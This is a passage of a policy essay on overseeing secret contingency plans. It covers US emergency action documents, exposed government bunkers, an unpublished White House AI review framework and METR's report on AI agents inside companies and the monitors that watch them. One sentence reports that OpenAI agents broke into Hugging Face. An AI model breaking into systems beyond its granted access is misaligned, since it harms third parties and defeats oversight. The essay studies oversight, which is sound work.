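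DeFazio (2007), in *America Needs a Plan to Provide for Continuity of Government*, told the House that the public version of the continuity-of-government plan was "sketchy" and "clearly inadequate". "Maybe the plan just really doesn't exist," he said, or maybe it contained something outrageous. He had no evidence for either suspicion and no way to rule them out. If members of the committee responsible for homeland security couldn't read the plan, they couldn't reassure anyone else about it.

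Secrecy can also keep a plan from the people who have to carry it out. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained in 2008 that many officials responsible for acting on President Bush's directives on homemade bombs and computer security could not read them because he had classified them.

Presidential emergency action documents are even more secret. They are draft orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that a president could sign as soon as a crisis began. Officials first wrote them under President Eisenhower in case of a Soviet nuclear attack. The government has never declassified one, and none has leaked.

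Most of what outsiders know about them comes from other records. *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for disclosure, describes official reports from the 1960s. According to those reports, various drafts would have let the president detain "dangerous persons", censor the news, stop people from travelling abroad and suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court decide whether one's detention is lawful.

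The institute used freedom-of-information law to obtain more than 500 pages about the Bush administration's reviews of these documents between 2004 and 2008. The presidential library withheld another 6,000 pages. The released pages show that at least one draft dealt with a wartime law that lets the president shut down or seize "wire communication". The Brennan Center worries that a president might apply the law to the internet. Officials also added eight documents, bringing the total to 56.

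One memo from June 2008 says government lawyers were still revising a draft because of a recent Supreme Court opinion. The Brennan Center infers that this was the ruling allowing prisoners at Guantanamo Bay to challenge their detention in court, and that the draft concerned habeas corpus. If so, government lawyers were checking the drafts against the law, but they worked for the president whose powers they were reviewing, and nobody outside the executive branch knows what they changed.

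The released records contain no sign that the Bush administration consulted Congress about its emergency action documents. Administrations must report even covert military and intelligence operations to eight senior members of Congress, as the Brennan Center notes, but the law doesn't require them to report emergency action documents.

Members of both parties have proposed disclosure laws. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2020 that lapsed that December, according to BillTrack50's *REIGN Act of 2020* (2020). The U.S. Senate's *REPUBLIC Act* (2024), a bill from the Republican Rand Paul, would have given two congressional committees every existing document within 15 days and each new or revised one within three days. It would also have given the committees' leaders from both parties the necessary clearances and required federal employees to cooperate.

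Paul's bill also defined the documents broadly, so that a president could not avoid it by renaming them. It covered any plan, written or not, that would change how the government operated once the president declared an emergency. A law on AI contingency plans would need a similar clause, or Aldermoor could file a thin plan and keep the real instructions in a staff handbook.

Paul's bill did not pass. A bill in the current U.S. Congress repeats its disclosure duty, and the House's *Protecting Our Democracy Act* (2026), which Democrat Jamie Raskin introduced in May, has a similar section. Neither has become law. Paul's bill would have let the committees read the documents but not order the president to change them. If the committees had found something alarming, they would have had to persuade the rest of Congress to act, possibly without telling most members why.

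### Two exposed bunkers

In February 1963 four British anti-nuclear activists found a secret bunker near Warren Row in Berkshire and got in through an unlocked door inside its boiler house. It was Regional Seat of Government 6, one of the places from which officials would have run the country after a nuclear attack. Members of the group returned within two weeks, copied papers and left with a suitcase of material. Carroll, who interviewed four of the group decades later, reports in *Danger! Official Secret* (2010) that they posted 3,000 copies of a pamphlet on 10 April. They called themselves the Spies for Peace, and the police never caught them.

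The pamphlet named the sites of several of the bunkers and listed staff and telephone numbers, according to *Peace News*. It also gave the results of military exercises, which suggested that a nuclear attack would reduce Britain to chaos. An official told the *Daily Express* that the document could be valuable to spies.

Two weeks later, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan condemned the breach of security but told Parliament that the disclosure was "not seriously damaging to the national interest" (Hansard, 1963). He said people had long known that the regional headquarters existed, but not exactly where they were. He thought the details came from papers for an exercise the previous September, and admitted that nobody could keep a secret among the about 4,000 people who had taken part.

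Simple arithmetic supports him. If each of 4,000 people has only a one in a thousand chance of leaking a document, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 98%. With ten readers, it is about 1%. These figures assume that people act independently, and they exclude theft, which is how burglars got the papers in this case. The difference between the two figures shows why a government might trust ten cleared reviewers with a plan it could not keep secret during a large exercise.

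The government had asked newspapers not to publish the locations and other details of the bunkers, and Macmillan refused to withdraw the request. George Brown, of the opposition, asked him to distinguish between what was secret and what was merely embarrassing. Harold Wilson, the leader of the opposition, pointed out that Prague Radio had already broadcast the pamphlet's contents. By then the restriction was mainly keeping the information from British newspaper readers, since the Soviet bloc already had it.

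Another MP, Sydney Silverman, recalled that everyone had known who the regional commissioners were during the Second World War. He wanted Parliament to discuss how elected politicians would control the people put in charge after an attack. Secrecy about the bunkers had helped officials avoid that question, which had nothing to do with the bunkers' locations.

Carroll argues that the episode made the British public more suspicious of its leaders, although the Profumo scandal was also developing at the time. Many people were shocked to learn that the government had made detailed arrangements for its own survival and very few for theirs. One Conservative MP thought publishing the government's plans more widely would raise morale, because some people wrongly believed it had none "except to cater for a few at the top". If Aldermoor's plan became public in the same way, the first thing hospital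 managers noticed might be that it put protecting the company's servers ahead of protecting their patients.

Exposing the Greenbrier bunker did more practical damage. In the late 1950s the US government began building a shelter for Congress under a luxury hotel in West Virginia. The shelter could not withstand a direct nuclear hit, so it was safe only while its location stayed secret. The *Washington Times* and the *Washington Post* revealed the location in May 1992.

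House Speaker Thomas Foley had asked both papers not to publish. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker*, their editors said he argued that publication might endanger national security and make a House already troubled by scandal look worse. Congressional leaders from both parties then issued a statement condemning the articles. Three years later the government decommissioned the bunker, as TIME's *A Brief History of the Greenbrier Resort* recounts.

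This is strong evidence for keeping locations secret, because one newspaper article ended the usefulness of a site that cost $14 million to build. But secrecy had also protected a plan that no longer made much sense. The hotel is about five hours' drive from Washington, and a Soviet missile could have arrived in about half an hour, a much shorter warning than the plan had assumed. The reporter's sources came forward because they considered the bunker outdated, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Greenbrier Government Relocation Facility, West Virginia*. Most members of Congress did not know the bunker existed, so they could not have questioned the plan or practised getting there.

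Richard Gephardt, the House majority leader, signed the joint statement condemning the articles. The same day, he issued his own statement calling the bunker "a relic of the Cold War" that had outlived its usefulness, according to Deseret News' *U.S. maintains secret bunker for top officials*. The top leaders of Congress were among the few people supposed to know about the bunker. If Gephardt already thought it was useless before the articles appeared, he had not used his position to get it closed. The government may have had a replacement ready, since WBEZ's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* reported in 2011 that Congress had another secret site.

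### The White House's unpublished framework

The US government now also reviews AI models in private, under an unpublished framework. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to write the framework. Companies that choose to take part give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

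Journalists learned some of the framework's contents from people at the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. During a review, the company must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the government take part and want to see each model as close to its release as possible, which leaves them little time to insist on changes.

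The administration has barely explained its secrecy. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order requires officials to classify the process for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the results help determine which models the framework covers. That part of the secrecy is easy to defend, because tests are of little use once developers have seen them, and foreign governments could learn from them which abilities worry American officials most.

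Hiding the rest is harder to defend. Coleman described the whole process as classified, but an official quoted by The Next Web suggested otherwise, saying that the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This statement gives no reason for refusing to publish. The White House did not answer when reporters asked for its reasons, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Officials had nevertheless told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

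Critics from different political camps objected to the decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and said the country could not regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, feared a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted Congress to hold hearings because it thought the president was gaining too much power over AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reported.

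In September Axios reported that officials had not let the companies at the meeting scan or photograph the final text of the rules, so they had no copy and were essentially relying on memory. One source said the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies that they would know one when they were making it. Companies that were not invited knew even less, and might stay out of the voluntary reviews for that reason. The senators had complained of much the same problem in 2008, saying that officials expected people to follow instructions they couldn't read.

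The framework is a set of rules that reviewers would use to judge a contingency plan. Officials may have to keep Aldermoor's alarm settings secret, but that is no reason to hide the standard they use to judge those settings. Bank regulators, for example, published their assessment framework while keeping most of the banks' plans confidential. If the standard is also secret, the public can't tell how hard a test Aldermoor passed, or whether it was tested at all.

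### METR's agreement with four companies

METR has tried a more open form of confidential review. In May 2026 it published its first *Frontier Risk Report*, on the danger that AI agents working inside AI companies might deliberately cause harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information such as how the companies themselves used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents.

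METR gave each company a private report, then published a report of more than 300 pages on the industry as a whole, according to its lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026). Companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the rest, according to a copy of METR's announcement in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Google could therefore have stopped METR from printing a fact about its internal systems, but not from stating a conclusion that Google disliked.

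That division is sensible, but it leaves the companies with some influence. If a company refuses to let METR publish the evidence behind a harsh finding, readers have to take METR's word for it. A company may therefore withhold the most damaging facts and then complain that the finding lacks support. METR could reduce the problem by stating how often each company refused permission.

The agreement was a clear improvement on the terms of METR's earlier work. When METR tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, its confidentiality agreements gave it no right to tell outsiders what it had found. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, these were informal trials, and METR should not be considered to have audited either model.

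METR also shows how a small organisation can protect other people's secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the organisation sorts information into six levels and gives unreleased models code names such as "playful-panda". Only researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and the organisation keeps a log of slips and near misses. An auditor who held several developers' alarm settings would need at least this much protection, because a single breach could expose them all.

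The same rules limit what the public can learn. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. In conversation, they should also avoid sweeping claims such as "no company's model can do this task", although METR can make such claims officially. If a METR researcher had read Aldermoor's plan and thought it hopeless, she could not tell a journalist. The public would have to wait for METR's next report, and Aldermoor would have to take part in it.

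METR relies on donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, so it does not need the companies' fees. But the companies give METR access and free use of their models, and it cannot do this work if they stop. xAI was not among the four participants, and any of the four could decline next time. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the campaign group Secure AI Now, argues that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory.

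METR also had no power to make the companies act on what it told them. About two months after its report came out, agents from OpenAI, one of the four participants, broke into Hugging Face. The public doesn't know whether METR's private report to OpenAI contained a warning that might have prevented the break-in.

### What confidential reviewers need

For a few readers to do the public's work, they need independence, expertise, full access to the plan, the power to compel changes, and the freedom to publish a verdict. None of the closed reviews described above has all five:

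| Condition | Emergency action documents | White House review of AI models | METR's 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No. The reviewers work for the president. | Reviewers are independent of the companies, but not of the president. | Largely. Donors fund METR, but companies choose whether to let it in. |
| Expertise | Government lawyers | The public doesn't know who the reviewers are. | Specialists in testing AI models |
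| Full access | Executive officials only; Congress has none | Models shortly before release | Internal models and whatever other information the companies agreed to share |
| Power to compel changes | The president decides. | None in the voluntary framework, though officials have used export controls | None |
| Public verdict | None | None announced | Yes, on the industry; the reports on each company are private |

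For its reviewers to be independent, Aldermoor should not be able to choose them, pay them directly or hire them the following year. The reviewers should also be able to criticise the government, because a regulator that had failed to prepare for Aldermoor's phone call might prefer to keep quiet about it. Two sets of readers who answer to different people, such as an agency and a congressional committee, would make such silence less likely.

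Reviewing a plan takes several kinds of expertise, but not every expert has to see the whole plan. A few hospital managers, for example, could check the entry on cover for customers without reading the rest.

Overseers' access has to include the drill records and the people who would carry out the plan. DeFazio's experience suggests that access must also be a legal right, because the White House could withdraw its permission without explanation. California officials receive confidential summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, but a summary lets the company choose what the officials learn.

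Reviewers who can only advise may end up in Gephardt's position, knowing about a bad plan that stays in force. Reviewers should be able to set a deadline for fixing the plan and restrict the company's work if it misses the deadline, as bank regulators can. A congressional committee can't do this alone, so an agency would have to do it, with the committee overseeing the agency.

The public then needs to hear the result, and how much it can learn from that depends on how strict the reviewers are. Suppose half of all developers have plans that would work. Strict reviewers pass 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones. If they pass Aldermoor's plan, the chance that it would work rises from 50% to about 82%. Lenient reviewers pass 95% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones, so a pass from them raises the chance only to about 54%.

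Outsiders who can't read the plans can still tell these reviewers apart by the share of plans each one fails. The strict ones would fail 45% of plans and the lenient ones 12.5%. With only five or six leading developers, one round of reviews would be too few to tell which kind a reviewer is, but several rounds would start to show the difference. The agency should therefore publish every result, including the failures, along with the standard it used, whether it watched a drill, and which repairs are overdue.

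The agency would still have to omit unfixed weaknesses from its published review. If the company and the agency disagreed about whether a sentence was safe to publish, a judge with security clearance could read the plan and decide. If the company made that decision, it could block criticism of its own plan.
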